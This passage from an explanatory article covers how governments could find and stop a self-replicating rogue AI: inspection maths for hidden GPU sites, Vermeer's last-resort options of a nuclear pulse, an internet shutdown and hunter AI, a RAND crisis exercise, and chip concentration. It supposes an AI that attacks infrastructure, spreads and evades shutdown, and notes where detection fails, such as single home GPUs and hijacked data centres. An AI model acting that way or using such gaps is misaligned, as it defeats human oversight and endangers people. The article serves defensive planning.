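Utilities have done similar work before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at some 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers paid for and cut the theft by more than 80%.

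A site behind the meter of a much larger business is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the hidden site, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for 16 GPUs. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of k hidden sites among N buildings, they need about

inspections = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

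Training a model with 10²⁶ operations within two years would take about 130 such sites. The formula gives roughly 5,300 inspections, or fewer than 3,000 a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by the US workplace safety agency. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites and is harder to catch, requiring about 24,000 inspections a year. That number rises to about 40,000 if small sites could also hide inside the very large businesses where inspectors would otherwise look for bigger clusters. These estimates assume that an inspector never overlooks the GPUs.

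A runaway AI reverses the inspectors' problem. Finding one site may expose a secret training project, but stopping a population that can replicate means finding every site. For a 95% chance of finding all k, random inspections must cover

inspections = N × 0.95^(1/k).

With 130 sites, inspectors would have to visit all but about 90 of the 235,000 buildings. Random inspections alone would be hopeless, but the first site found would probably help, because its network traffic and bills could lead inspectors to others.

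Power monitoring would also miss the smallest copies. A single GPU would raise a home's average draw from 1.2 kilowatts to about 2.8. When Sacramento's utility searched for cannabis growers, it looked for customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts. An AI that hijacked GPUs in a registered data centre wouldn't create a new site to detect. The study also doesn't cover sites that generate their own electricity.

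### An electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer's paper assumes that such searches have failed and that the AI threatens the survival of the government or of humanity. He considered only options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone. This excludes cutting power to individual data centres, dividing networks and negotiating with other countries, so his findings apply only to last resorts.

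The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. The fast first part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components connected to it.

One explosion produces a field of more than 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 km². Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spread out in time, because the atmosphere must recover between them.

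Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to a tenth, and large computing sites may have similar protection. The power grid has long, exposed lines, so the pulse might damage the grid more than the computers it was meant to destroy. Both the AI and the people fighting it would then lose electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

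Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there instead. If they don't, they can't be sure the pulse will reach it.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. It could target any of three parts of the internet: the routes between networks, the domain name system, or the physical connections.

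Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest international providers withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control almost all of these providers at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up other routes through machines it controlled.

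The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This concentration makes DNS easier to target, but many other servers store copies of its information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers went down. Palisade's agent could make about 26 consecutive hops in that time. An AI could also use the numbers directly, since DNS is, in Vermeer's words, "a solution to a human problem". The Amazon failure, which began with a missing DNS record, likewise left existing virtual machines running.

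Physical disconnection would be more robust but much slower. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disrupting more than that would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would still carry some data.

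If a partial shutdown left only slow links, copying the AI's weights would become much harder, but sending commands would be less affected. The shutdown could therefore slow the AI's spread without stopping its copies from coordinating.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, public safety services and utilities, and the defenders would lose their main means of communication. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing or DNS might work for a time, but considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible. None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached.

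### Sending other AI after it

The last option is specialised AI that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

A worm called Welchia tried something similar in 2003. It removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic disrupted many networks. Unlike Blaster, a hunter AI's opponent could adapt, so developers would have to give the hunter considerable freedom. More freedom would increase the risk that people would lose control of the hunter too.

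The hunter AI's main advantage would be hardware. The rogue AI would have to steal or rent GPUs, while governments could give the hunter entire data centres. The concentration of chips among a few friendly owners would help most here. Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

He suggests that governments could combine the three, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only if everything else failed. The specialised AI would have to come first because it needs the same network that a shutdown would disable, but waiting for it to work would give the rogue AI more time to spread. More broadly, he advises preventing such a crisis and agreeing on a response with other countries beforehand, which would make local and national measures more useful.

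### RAND's exercise: 50 people and an unknown attacker

RAND also tested how officials might decide under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the US president's senior security advisers.

In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

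The discussions centered on who was responsible. If China had attacked, participants wanted a forceful response that would deter it from acting elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so an AI could gain time because governments suspected each other, even if it made no attempt to mislead them.

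Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. But participants didn't know which systems to disconnect first, or whether the government could disconnect them. Many of the systems belonged to private companies, some of them foreign. Participants also wanted communications that the AI couldn't have compromised, backup systems for essential services, and a direct channel to China. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 might meet the last need.

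The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because Smith and colleagues wrote the attack into the scenario. Its findings about preparation are more convincing. People with relevant experience repeatedly asked for shutdown plans and a list of vulnerable systems, which would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

### Should AI chips stay in a few places?

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that shutting down an AI is relatively simple if it runs only in data centres, but they aren't sure that anyone could do it if the AI has spread across personal computers. Barnett therefore recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to use chips in large data centres over the internet.

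Concentration has drawbacks. When many services depend on one region, an accident there affects all of them, as Amazon's customers found. A few companies also gain power over everyone who needs their chips. An AI that took over a very large site would gain a huge amount of hardware at once.

Most essential services don't need AI chips, which reduces the conflict between resilience and control. South Korea could have saved its civil servants' files by keeping copies on ordinary disks in a second city. A government can spread its records and payment systems widely while keeping large GPU clusters in relatively few places. Hospitals or power companies that come to depend on AI would need a second source of computing power, but two or three well-guarded sites in different regions could provide it.

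Chips that people already own are a more serious problem for this policy. Barnett warns that the wide spread of AI hardware may be effectively irreversible, and that nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. New sales rules could still make it harder to find 18 linked GPUs for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they would do little about a model that runs on a graphics card somebody already has at home.
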